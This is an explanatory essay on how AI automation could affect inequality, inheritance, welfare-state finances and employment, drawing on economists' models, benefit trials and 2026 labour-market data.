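A person who inherits nothing can now work, save and buy shares, and the machines and buildings that older people have paid for make her work more valuable. Without wages she would have nothing to save. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents own, how many children they have and how much they pass on.

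Suppose two couples each have $1 million. One leaves 80% of it to an only child, who gets $800,000. The other leaves 40% to be shared by four children, who get $100,000 each. If the children make the same choices as their parents and all capital earns the same return, the 8-to-1 gap becomes 64 to 1 in the next generation. Today all five children could earn similar wages, which would keep their incomes much closer together.

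Entrepreneurs also displace old wealth from time to time, since many of the largest new fortunes go to founders who were not already rich. If AI systems started the firms, the new fortunes would go to whoever owned those systems. Old fortunes have often shrunk because heirs spent them, but in an automated economy a spendthrift's descendants could never earn the money back. Trammell and Patel therefore expect rich families to rely more on trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly.

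Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earned 20% and spent 5% would double its assets about every five years.

If people lived much longer but had children at the same age, heirs might be poor for most of their lives and rich at the end, unless their parents passed the money on earlier. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the very rich would die at all, since AI powerful enough to do all work would probably also cure ageing. They would then keep their fortunes.

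### Countries whose main asset is labour

The world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Their many workers produce little because they lack good equipment and methods, which are easier to import than to invent. Once machines can run without workers, a new machine earns no more in a poor country than in a rich one. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital its people owned at the start. If one country's people owned $200,000 each and another's owned $10,000, the first would remain about twenty times as rich.

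Factories could still move to poor countries, since they would no longer need skilled workers nearby. But a foreign-owned factory with no workers would bring the host country little besides taxes and payments for land and electricity.

Natural resources would help some countries. The Gulf states attract data centres because they have oil. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would get only the 5% or so of world income that goes to resource owners. Foreigners own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's. Trammell and Patel therefore think redistribution between countries would be even more valuable than it is today, and even less likely.

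Cheap open models could help poor countries before then. A rural clinic could get expert advice it could never have afforded, while local people still did the physical work. That advantage would last only until robots could do the physical work too.

### Who would still own the machines

The argument assumes that the law will keep protecting private property and that people will own that property. Mowshowitz accepts that extreme inequality follows arithmetically from these assumptions, but he doubts them. If AI systems can own assets, the wealth of those that invest for the highest return will outgrow that of every human owner. If they can't, it becomes hard to run an economy in which they do the trading. He adds that groups with great wealth but little power have often lost their wealth, and that human owners could become such a group.

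Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, also finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains subject to human control and 2025 property law. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of it. If they kept control and it made goods abundant, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

Property rules could also change well before full automation. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, a post on the blog Better Than Random, argues that owners could become unchallengeable only if automation happened overnight. Voters in rich countries already elect populists out of anger, although they live better than any earlier generation. If their lives got much worse, they would demand redistribution or revolt long before anybody had an army of robots.

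These objections concern how likely the outcome is. Trammell and Patel describe what would happen if governments did little and property rights held, and they want governments to act. Whether people could still force redistribution after losing their economic importance is a separate question.

### Unequal but not necessarily poor

For a given amount of capital, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, but only up to a point. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. More automation raises wages when the labour share is above that level.

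In a standard formula, the wage is s × k^(1−s), where s is labour's share and k is capital per worker. With k at 10, the wage is 1.5 when labour gets 60%, peaks at 1.6 when it gets 43%, and falls to 0.8 when it gets 10%. With k at 100, a 10% share gives a wage of 6.3, against 3.8 for a 60% share. So workers can earn high wages with a small share if there is enough capital, but for any given amount of capital, wages eventually fall as the share approaches zero.

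Someone with savings could also live well while falling far behind the rich. If capital earned 20% a year, $100,000 in shares would bring in $20,000 a year. If she spent all of that income while the wealth of the rich grew by 18% a year, her income would stay the same, but her wealth relative to theirs would fall by more than 99% within 30 years. At the 3–5% returns in Albrecht's model, she would get only $3,000 to $5,000 a year from her shares, although she could also earn a wage in his economy. The quarter of Americans without any wealth would get nothing from capital in either case.

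Thompson asks why it should matter who owns the robots if they satisfy everyone's material wants. He thinks people mind because they judge their lives by comparison with others. He adds that anyone who expects such jealousy to survive abundance should also expect people to go on wanting the work of other humans, which would preserve some jobs. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing while others owned galaxies. But he thinks people are often right to fear inequality because it brings power, and quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says that some technology billionaires have already used their money to gain political influence.

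Abundance alone would not ensure that everyone could eat. A robot that could bake bread for a person without money could also make something for a customer who can pay, and its owner decides which. Mowshowitz writes that prices would fall, but that "anyone without enough capital starves anyway" unless somebody gives them an income. He also thinks a very small tax would be enough to prevent this in so rich an economy. If output rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while wages fell from 60 to zero, a 6% tax on the owners' income would replace all the lost wages.

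## The view that the welfare state can absorb redundancy

A tax on owners replaces lost wages only if the money goes every month to the people who lost them. Bruenig argues that rich countries already know how to do this. In an essay reissued in September by the online magazine The Argument, he says AI calls for no new kind of policy, because taxes, universal benefits and some public ownership would deal with unemployment caused by AI as they deal with any other unemployment.

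### Half the population already has no job

People who neither work nor own assets get nothing directly from a market economy. About 48% of Americans do no work in a given year, according to *The Simple Math of Poverty* (2025) from People's Policy Project, the think tank Bruenig founded. Children and elderly people make up nearly three quarters of them, and disabled people and students bring the figure to 86%. The rest include carers and the unemployed. A good welfare state supports each group, with benefits and services such as child benefit and schools, old-age pensions, disability benefits, student grants, carers' allowances and unemployment benefits.

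Bruenig thinks AI would simply add people to groups that governments already support. Americans already go from having a job to not having one more than 60 million times a year. He also thinks more productive technology makes the task easier. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* gives two reasons. Welfare states are limited by scarcity, because every pension takes goods and services that somebody else could have used, and by the worry that benefits and high taxes discourage work. Automation eases the first limit by producing more to share. It eases the second because, if people's work is worth less, it matters less when some of them stop.

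However, the 48% figure overstates the precedent, because most people without jobs live with someone who has one. Only about 16% of Americans live in families where nobody works. Parents' wages pay for most of a child's food and housing, and the state adds some support. If both parents lose their jobs, the state has to support all three people instead of just helping with the child. If half of all workers lost their jobs, the number of non-working Americans per worker would rise from just under one to nearly three.

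### What it would cost

Suppose an economy produces 100, and 60 workers earn 1 each. Half of them lose their jobs to AI, and the state pays each of those 30 people 70% of their old wage. The table gives the cost with and without a rise in output.

| | Before | Output rises to 130 | Output stays at 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Non-wage income | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Benefits for displaced workers | 0 | 21 | 21 |
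| Benefits as a share of output | 0% | 16% | 21% |
| Benefits as a share of non-wage income | 0% | 21% | 30% |
| Left for owners if they pay it all | 40 | 79 | 49 |

Owners come out ahead in both cases, although they pay for all the benefits. They would be worse off than at the start only if output fell below 91. Part of their gain comes from the 30% cut in the displaced workers' income, and without growth all of it does. If all 60 workers lost their jobs and output rose to 130, the same benefit would cost 42, or 32% of output, and owners would still keep more than twice what they had before.

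The task would be harder than the example suggests. Some non-wage income goes to replacing worn-out machines, and spending that money on benefits would run down the capital stock. In the United States, replacing them takes about a third of the income that does not go to employees. If it took a third here, the benefits would cost 32% of the remaining non-wage income with growth and 45% without it. AI hardware also loses value faster than most equipment. The state would lose the taxes on the vanished wages, which already pay for other people's pensions and schools. Owners might also invest less or move their capital abroad.

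Firms could also lay people off years before AI raised output much, so a country might have to get through the conditions in the last column of the table before it reached those in the middle one. The 30 people still at work might earn less, because 30 others would want their jobs. But if AI made goods cheaper, 70% of an old wage would buy more than it used to.

### Benefits that depend on having worked

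Unemployment insurance is the obvious first defence, because it already exists and claimants don't have to prove that AI took their job. An American who loses a job generally gets about half of their former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that people whose whole occupation is shrinking may need longer than that to find work. Governments limit the duration because people search harder as their benefits run out, but that is a good reason only when there are jobs to find.

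Unemployment insurance also does nothing for someone who finds a new job at much lower pay, which is common after technological change. A decade after American telephone companies replaced their operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. Wage insurance replaces part of the lost pay, but only for people who find another job. Until 2022, an American scheme for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years.

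The differences between benefits are greatest for a young person who leaves school and never finds work at all:

| Support | What it depends on | A person who has never had a job gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance | Recent wages | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | An old wage and a lower new one | Nothing |
| Earnings-related pension | Wages over a lifetime | Little or nothing |
| Health insurance from an employer | A current job in the family | Nothing of their own |
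| Child benefit or flat-rate pension | Age | The full amount |
| Public schools and health care | Living in the country | Full use |
| Means-tested aid | Low income, and often age, disability or having children | A varying amount |
| Basic income | Living in the country | The full amount |

Redundancy could reduce both the contributions that fund contributory schemes and the pensions workers later receive from them. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that automation could sharply cut the number of people paying into American programmes such as Social Security, the public pension system, which already supports a growing number of retired people. Dynan and colleagues add that anyone out of work for years would earn fewer pension credits, so long-term redundancy at 45 would lower their income at 75 unless Congress changed the formula.

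The American system also has a gap that redundant workers would fall into. In 2017 social programmes reduced poverty by 69% among elderly people, 60% among disabled adults and 44% among children, according to *The safety net should work for working-age adults* (2024). Working-age adults with neither a disability nor dependants get much less help. Bruenig's argument therefore shows more convincingly what a generous welfare state could do than what the American one would do without new laws.

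Several proposals are meant to close the gap in advance. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* recommends replacing the patchwork of state schemes with a national minimum unemployment benefit and automatic triggers that extend support when layoffs jump. *Resilient by Design* combines two schemes, each for a different possible future. The first would offer people displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If jobs became scarce throughout the economy, the government would raise this payment, using the bank details it already had.

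### Keeping benefits in step with output

Even where people qualify, benefits do not automatically grow with the economy. Social Security bases a new retiree's pension on wages, then raises it only with prices. If AI doubled output while wages stayed flat, pensions would also stay flat.

Dynan and colleagues estimate how the US federal budget would change under four scenarios in which Congress leaves the rules as they are. In the harshest, productivity grows by an extra percentage point a year, unemployment ends up 2 points higher, 4% of the population leaves the labour force, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. After 30 years, GDP is 35% higher than it would otherwise have been. Federal debt is 49 percentage points of GDP below the official projection of 175%, even though owners pay low tax rates on their gains. The estimate omits the extra means-tested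 benefits that the displaced workers, now poorer, would claim, so it supports Bruenig less than it first appears to.

The scenario removes about 6% of workers. By a rough calculation, if employees' pay starts at half of GDP, giving those people 70% of an average wage would cost about 1.6% of GDP in the thirtieth year. Over the three decades, it would add debt worth perhaps a quarter of GDP, which is about half of the scenario's improvement in debt. The government could therefore afford the support in this scenario, but much of the improvement exists only because other spending grows more slowly than the economy. In the mildest scenario, where everyone's income grows together, this slower growth accounts for 30 of the 39 points by which debt improves. Dynan and colleagues doubt that it would last, since American politicians have generally kept most kinds of spending roughly stable relative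 to GDP.

Basic income raises the same problem more clearly, because a government has to set its size directly. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note that a fixed cash payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They compare tying the payment to total output with tying it to capital.

In the economy above, output is 130, wages are 30, capital income is 100 and the total payment is 21. If output doubles to 260 while wages stay at 30, capital income rises to 230. A fixed payment then shrinks from 16% of output to 8%. A payment tied to output doubles to 42, and one tied to capital income rises to about 48. The last two grow at different rates while capital's share of income is rising, but at almost the same rate once nearly all income goes to capital. Tying the payment to the amount of capital rather than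 its income is riskier for the state, because the bill would keep growing even if returns fell.

Growiec and colleagues also show why the source of the money matters more than the payment itself. If a person with 10 and a person with 90 each receive 20, the gap between them is still 80. It narrows only if the second person pays more of the cost. They conclude that a basic income funded by taxes on capital and tied to capital income could hold down inequality even under full automation, but they expect owners to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly. Universal basic capital is an alternative that gives each person a share of capital income through a right they cannot sell. It grows with capital without a formula, but it requires a change in ownership.

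### Pensions and the pandemic

Spending 16% of output on people who do not work would not be unusual, since Italy spends about that much on public pensions alone. Pensions are in one respect harder to fund than AI redundancy, because an ageing country has to support more retired people with fewer workers and gets no extra output. But Italy took decades to reach that level, and its pensioners had paid contributions. Dynan and colleagues observe that Americans regard Social Security as something they earned, which gives it political protection that other benefits lack.

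The pandemic tested how quickly governments could replace lost wages. In 2020 the US government added $600 a week to unemployment benefits for four months and opened them to gig workers and the self-employed. Britain paid up to 80% of furloughed employees' wages, supporting 11.7 million jobs at a cost of about £70 billion. On the US Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts benefits, American poverty fell from nearly 12% in 2019 to about 9% in 2020, even though unemployment reached its highest level since the Depression that year.

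So governments can replace wages on an enormous scale within weeks if they want to, though they did it badly in places. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recalls that some Americans waited months for their money, and NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* says organised criminals had worked out how to defraud the programmes by the time they were running. Governments also borrowed most of the money and expected nearly everybody to go back to work, neither of which would be true of permanent redundancy.

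### What basic income trials found

No country has a permanent basic income, according to Growiec and colleagues. The closest example is Alaska's yearly dividend from a state investment fund, which the People's Policy Project credits with cutting the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40%. Most other evidence on basic income comes from trials.

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) ran one of the largest guaranteed-income trials in the United States. They randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in two states to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* reports that recipients' income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the comparison group's, or 15 cents for each dollar they received. Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the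 labour market and worked one to two hours a week less. Their partners also cut their hours. Incomes excluding the payments still rose over time in both groups, by 52% among recipients and 70% in the comparison group, according to the first results reported in Axios' *How extra cash changes lives* (2024).

Other trials have found smaller effects. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years, and they worked slightly more than similar people on ordinary benefits. Growiec and colleagues think the evidence overall shows gains in well-being and security, with limited harm to work.

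These results matter most while employers still need people, because a 15-cent loss on the dollar then makes a basic income more expensive and shrinks the output that pays for it. If machines did the work anyway, it would hardly matter that people worked less. Outside donors or existing budgets funded the trials, so the results cannot show how a national scheme would affect prices or the people paying higher taxes. Participants also knew the money would stop, so few had reason to give up a career.

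A national scheme looks more expensive than it is, partly because the state can take back much of the money in tax from the people it pays. In the example economy, paying 0.7 to all 60 people of working age would cost 42 instead of 21. But if the state took back 0.7 in tax from each of the 30 still earning a wage, the net cost would be 21 again. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research group, makes this point about a basic income at the rate of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Even after abolishing all means-tested benefits, the government would have to raise VAT, income tax or National Insurance substantially, but much of the increase would come from the same people who received the payment, according to GB News' *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister*.

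### Darren Jones's warning

Darren Jones, then chief secretary to Britain's prime minister, bluntly challenged this view on 4 June 2026, when he told a business dinner that if wealth came through technology more than through workers, "we will not be able to afford to pay out of work benefits". The political blog Guido Fawkes (2026) published his words. Jones said that this was not a problem yet but could become one within a decade. He repeated the warning in September, after leaving the cabinet, and IBTimes UK's *Darren Jones Warns AI Job Shock Could 'Crack' UK Economy* (2026) reported his fear of a populist backlash.

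In *A modern Britain*, a lecture given on 30 November, Jones (2026) cited Windfall Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, reduce tax revenue from their work by up to £50 billion, and add up to £20 billion to welfare spending. At the upper end, the lost revenue and extra spending together would exceed Britain's defence budget.

Most of the £70 billion is lost tax, so the warning is more about the state's revenue than the cost of benefits. If the largest estimates describe the same scenario, £20 billion in benefits for seven million people is less than £2,900 each a year. The average is so small presumably because many would find other work or fail to qualify, and because British benefits are low. Paying all seven million 70% of a £30,000 wage would cost £147 billion, or about 5% of GDP, which is roughly what Britain would gain if AI raised its output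 by 5%.

Jones is right about the squeeze on the state's finances, and an article in AB magazine, an accountancy journal, makes the same objection to basic income. But benefits would be unaffordable only if the state could not collect enough from the people who gain from AI. Jones himself wants Britain to share in the rewards of AI, which would make the benefits affordable.

### Income without work

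Leontief imagined an economy so automated that it needed only one worker, to flip the switch. Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, recalls that Leontief then asked who would get the wealth and what everyone else would do. Welfare benefits address only the question of who gets the wealth.

Many Americans want work as well as income. Bruenig cites a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and 17% preferred direct income support. Dynan and colleagues report a survey that asked 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. In that survey, 67% thought this future would be mostly bad, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity, and 21% thought it would be mostly good. For income in that future, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose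 a monthly payment to every adult.

In an experiment in a refugee camp, work improved people's mental well-being more than cash alone did, and two thirds of those with work were willing to carry on for a while without pay. But a refugee camp offers few other ways to fill a day. A German study suggests that the explanation is status. People who had been unemployed for a long time became much more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, when they still had no work but nobody expected them to have a job.

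If so, some of the harm might fade once large numbers of people were out of work, because being jobless would no longer be unusual. That is a guess about how attitudes would change, and it would do little for the first people to lose their jobs, since most of their neighbours would still be working. Studies of earlier layoffs found that long-serving male workers who lost their jobs had higher death rates for at least two decades afterwards.

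The state could instead pay people to work. In The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), the Democratic congressman Greg Casar proposes a mass public employment programme paid for by the AI industry. Hiring all 30 displaced workers in the example at their old wage would cost 30, or 23% of an output of 130, compared with 16% for the benefit. The state would get care, teaching or repairs in return, which might well be worth the extra cost. It would be harder to make these jobs feel useful if everyone knew that a machine could do them better. Earlier retirement and shorter working weeks would spread the remaining jobs more widely, and Dynan and colleagues list both as options. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also accepts that financial support is necessary but not sufficient.

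### Countries that own little of the AI

The calculations so far assume that the owners live in the country that pays the benefits. Suppose instead that everything AI adds to non-wage income in the example economy goes to foreign firms. Output still rises from 100 to 130 and non-wage income from 40 to 100, but the extra 60 goes abroad. Residents' income falls from 100 to 70, made up of 30 in wages and 40 for domestic owners. Benefits of 21 would then take more than half of the domestic owners' income, although those owners would have gained nothing from AI.

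Growiec and colleagues find that foreign ownership can lower a country's total income while making it look more equal, because the richest owners no longer count as residents. Jones has the same worry, that Britain could become "a sophisticated customer of American technology". A country in this position would have to tax profits before they left, or tax what its residents and firms buy from abroad. Otherwise its welfare state would depend on the goodwill of foreign governments.

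Britain at least has rich residents, a large tax authority and assets abroad. Poor countries, whose people own little capital, would find it much harder to pay for benefits. Growiec and colleagues note the argument that a world in which machines could do all work would need a global basic income. No welfare state offers a precedent for that, because each has relied on a national government taxing its own economy to support its own people.

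## Are workers becoming redundant? The evidence so far

The welfare calculations assumed that AI had put half of all workers out of work, and nothing like that has happened yet. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, which is low by historical standards. Even so, the official measure of pay as a share of output has fallen to its lowest level since 1947, and employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI is most useful. These changes could be the beginning of economic redundancy, but both have other possible causes.

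### Low unemployment in a shrinking workforce

November was a weaker month for US jobs than the unemployment rate suggests. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs. Unemployment fell anyway because people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by 1 million over the year. If that million had kept looking for work without finding any, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.5%.

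Some people may have given up looking for work, but retirement and lower immigration also shrink a labour force. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, took the report as a sign of strength, because most people who want a job already have one. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The pattern of losses doesn't point to AI either. Leisure and hospitality, where AI does little of the work, lost 31,000 jobs, while manufacturing gained 13,000 with help from investment in AI.

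Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued in July 2026 that AI had not materially raised US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He noted that unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. He also found that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate than among other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year, and so far unemployment has fallen.

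Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Neither happened within the first year, but his range extends to 2030.

McCrory's comparison leaves out unemployed graduates who have never had a job, because government surveys classify unemployed people by their last job. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in highly exposed occupations had softened over the past year.

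### Beginners and call centres

The first effects would probably appear in hiring, because it is easier for a firm to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for them in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for other American firms. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI can do, then compared changes in employment within the same firm so that one company's bad year would not distort the result. After generative AI began to spread in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to those in the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

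A fall of this size would barely change the national unemployment rate. If the group contained 2 million people, for example, 13% would be 260,000, or 0.15% of the labour force. The fall could also have causes other than AI, such as technology firms' heavy hiring during the pandemic or the steep rise in interest rates from 2022. Comparing workers within a firm removes the effect of problems that affect the whole firm, but not the effect of a decision to cut back on programmers in particular.

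Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 1%. But their data end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks on their own.

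Call centres are the clearest case of an industry shrinking. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026), found that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the arrival of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. A loss of about 2% a year is slow for an industry whose product is conversation, and the Philippine industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025. So far the figures look like displacement, although many workers have moved into jobs that AI could take over next.

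### Why pay is a falling share of income

Employees' share of gross domestic income fell from 50.4% to 49.6% between the second and third quarters of 2026. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that drop is worth roughly $260 billion a year. Corporate profits are growing much faster than pay, according to International Business Times.

Most of the decline in the official US labour share came before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share was 66.2% at the end of 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. It fell from 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), to 52.7% in the third quarter, according to *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). About seven of the eleven points lost since 2000 were lost before ChatGPT existed, and the share is now little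 more than one point below its recent range.

The latest part of the decline comes from output per hour growing faster than pay. Productivity rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter, while hourly pay and benefits rose 0.7% after inflation. If firms' own prices rose as fast as consumer prices, that gap would lower the labour share by about 0.9 percentage points in a year. But AI may not be the cause of the extra productivity. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the recent gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

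Rising depreciation also lowers the compensation share. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 16 replaces worn-out equipment, and workers receive 60% of the other 84, or 50.4. If firms buy more chips, which lose value quickly, replacement might rise to 18. Workers who still received 60% of the rest would get 49.2, so their share of total income would fall by 1.2 points even though owners' share of the rest had not grown. Depreciation can't have risen that much in a single quarter, though, so it helps explain the slow decline more than the latest drop.

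The investment boom raises profits through the timing of costs. Say a cloud company pays $100 for chips that cost their American designer $40 to make. The designer records a $60 profit immediately. The cloud company spreads its $100 over five years, deducting only $20 in the first. The two firms' combined profits are $40 higher that year, even if the chips have earned nothing yet, and $20 lower in each of the next four. While investment in AI keeps growing, these early profits outweigh the later costs and push down the share of income going to pay. If the boom ended, the effect would reverse, unless the chips were earning enough to cover their cost.

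A lower compensation share is therefore weak evidence that AI is replacing people. It might partly reflect firms' heavy spending on machines they hope will replace people later.

### What AI can do in real jobs

AI can do much of the work in many occupations but not all of the work in any. The US Labor Department lists the tasks that make up each occupation, and McCrory found no occupation on the list in which Claude handles every task. Complex work still needs people to direct the system and catch its mistakes. People who know more about a subject succeed more often with AI and recover better when it goes wrong, which suggests that AI still complements expertise.

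The best evidence comes from firms that have tested AI on their own work. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take an unaided person two to four hours, twice the share in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of new models but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) graded six recent models against the standard it expects of its own employees, and none met it on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings, although two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

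AI that does 82% of what a job requires could let one employee do the work of two, even though a worker who did only that much might be a poor hire. Whether this reduces the number of jobs depends on how much more work customers want at the lower price.

Firms also use AI for much less than it can do. Economists at Anthropic estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of Americans' paid tasks, weighted by earnings, and that firms used it about 10% of the time on those tasks. AI was therefore involved in only about 1.4% of the country's paid work, so it would be surprising if national unemployment had already changed.

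### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use those estimates as the starting point for the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which the Anthropic Institute, a research body within the company, published in September. McCrory is one of the five authors. The model divides American workers into two groups. Cognitive workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, make up 62% of the total. The rest, such as builders and cleaners, do work that AI does not directly affect in the model.

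The model treats each job as a bundle of tasks, each done many times. A firm might use AI for one contract review but not the next. Where firms use AI, it either makes the worker faster or replaces the worker for that task.

What happens to the time saved depends on how readily customers switch to kinds of work that become cheaper. The authors set this elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5. It doesn't measure how readily firms replace people with machines. Suppose AI lets accountants work twice as fast and the price of accounts halves. At 0.5, customers buy about 41% more accounts, so the country needs about 29% fewer accountants. Some of the money customers save goes to work AI can't do, which raises demand for electricians and nurses.

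A redundant accountant can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job move between the two groups. In the model, searching outside one's own group is 17% as effective as searching within it, which reproduces this rate. Korinek and colleagues lower that figure to 8% and 4% in their two more disruptive scenarios, because many people would be looking for unfamiliar work at the same time. Managers and professionals also change group less readily than sales and office staff. Wages in cognitive jobs adjust slowly too, with half of any gap closing each year, so firms lay off people they might have kept at lower pay.

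The table gives the assumptions for 2030 and the results. GDP and wages are relative to an economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of paid tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often firms use it on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
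| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| **GDP** | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| **GDP growth in the year to 2030** | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Labour share (60% without AI)** | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| **Wages in cognitive jobs** | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| **Wages in other jobs** | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| **Unemployment, cognitive workers** | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| **Unemployment, all workers** | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

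All three scenarios start from the same figures for mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them arises after 2027. McCrory's finding that AI had not raised unemployment therefore fits all three so far, including the extreme one. Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, although other economic shocks could obscure the early signs.

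In August 2026 the polling firm Morning Consult also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the economists ran the answers through the model. The median respondent thought that by 2030 AI would do six of eight listed tasks as well as a professional, but that people would use it for only two fifths of what it could do. The median respondent also expected a displaced worker to take about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search. These answers produce a result close to the substantial scenario, with unemployment at 4.6%. But opinions varied widely. About 30% expected AI to save no time on tasks that suit it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half. The survey measures people's expectations, so it is not evidence of what AI will do.

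### The extreme scenario in numbers

If output in 2030 without AI is 100, workers would receive 60 and owners 40. In the extreme scenario, output is 132 and the labour share is 45%. Workers as a group would then earn about 60 (45% of 132), the same as without AI. Owners would receive about 72, so the whole gain goes to them.

Some workers gain a lot and others lose a lot. Cognitive workers would have earned about 37 of the 60 without AI. With AI, they have 21.5% fewer jobs at wages 11.5% lower, so they earn about 26. Other workers' earnings rise from about 23 to 34, because their wages are 34% higher and there are roughly 13% more of their jobs.

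Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave the rest of the economy more than 20% better off. The United States spends about the same share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare (its public health insurance for older people) combined. They note that no government has ever compensated workers on this scale for a change in technology.

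Even in this scenario, most people are not economically redundant. The average wage is 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI, and office workers who can move into construction end up better paid. But nearly one in five cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, and they are the ones in serious trouble.

That favorable average depends on the economists' assumption about how quickly firms can add machines. In their main version, the stock of capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns. If capital grew by only 1%, machines would stay scarce and expensive, and the average wage would be 9.2% lower than without AI. If firms could get unlimited capital at today's cost, the average wage would be 30% higher than without AI.

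Moderately capable AI could be harder to cope with than highly capable AI. Korinek and colleagues also model a case that combines the AI capabilities of their substantial scenario with scarce capital and the rate of replacement, lack of new tasks and difficulty in changing occupation of their extreme scenario. GDP is then only 7.2% higher than without AI, and keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would take 84% of that gain.

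### What the scenarios leave out

Job losses never reduce firms' sales in this model, so it cannot produce the spiral of layoffs and falling demand that Citrini described. It also contains no recessions, financial crises or government responses. Workers who move to a new occupation immediately earn the full wage there, whereas in studies of displaced workers, those who change occupation often take large pay cuts. The costs to individuals would therefore probably be higher than in the model.

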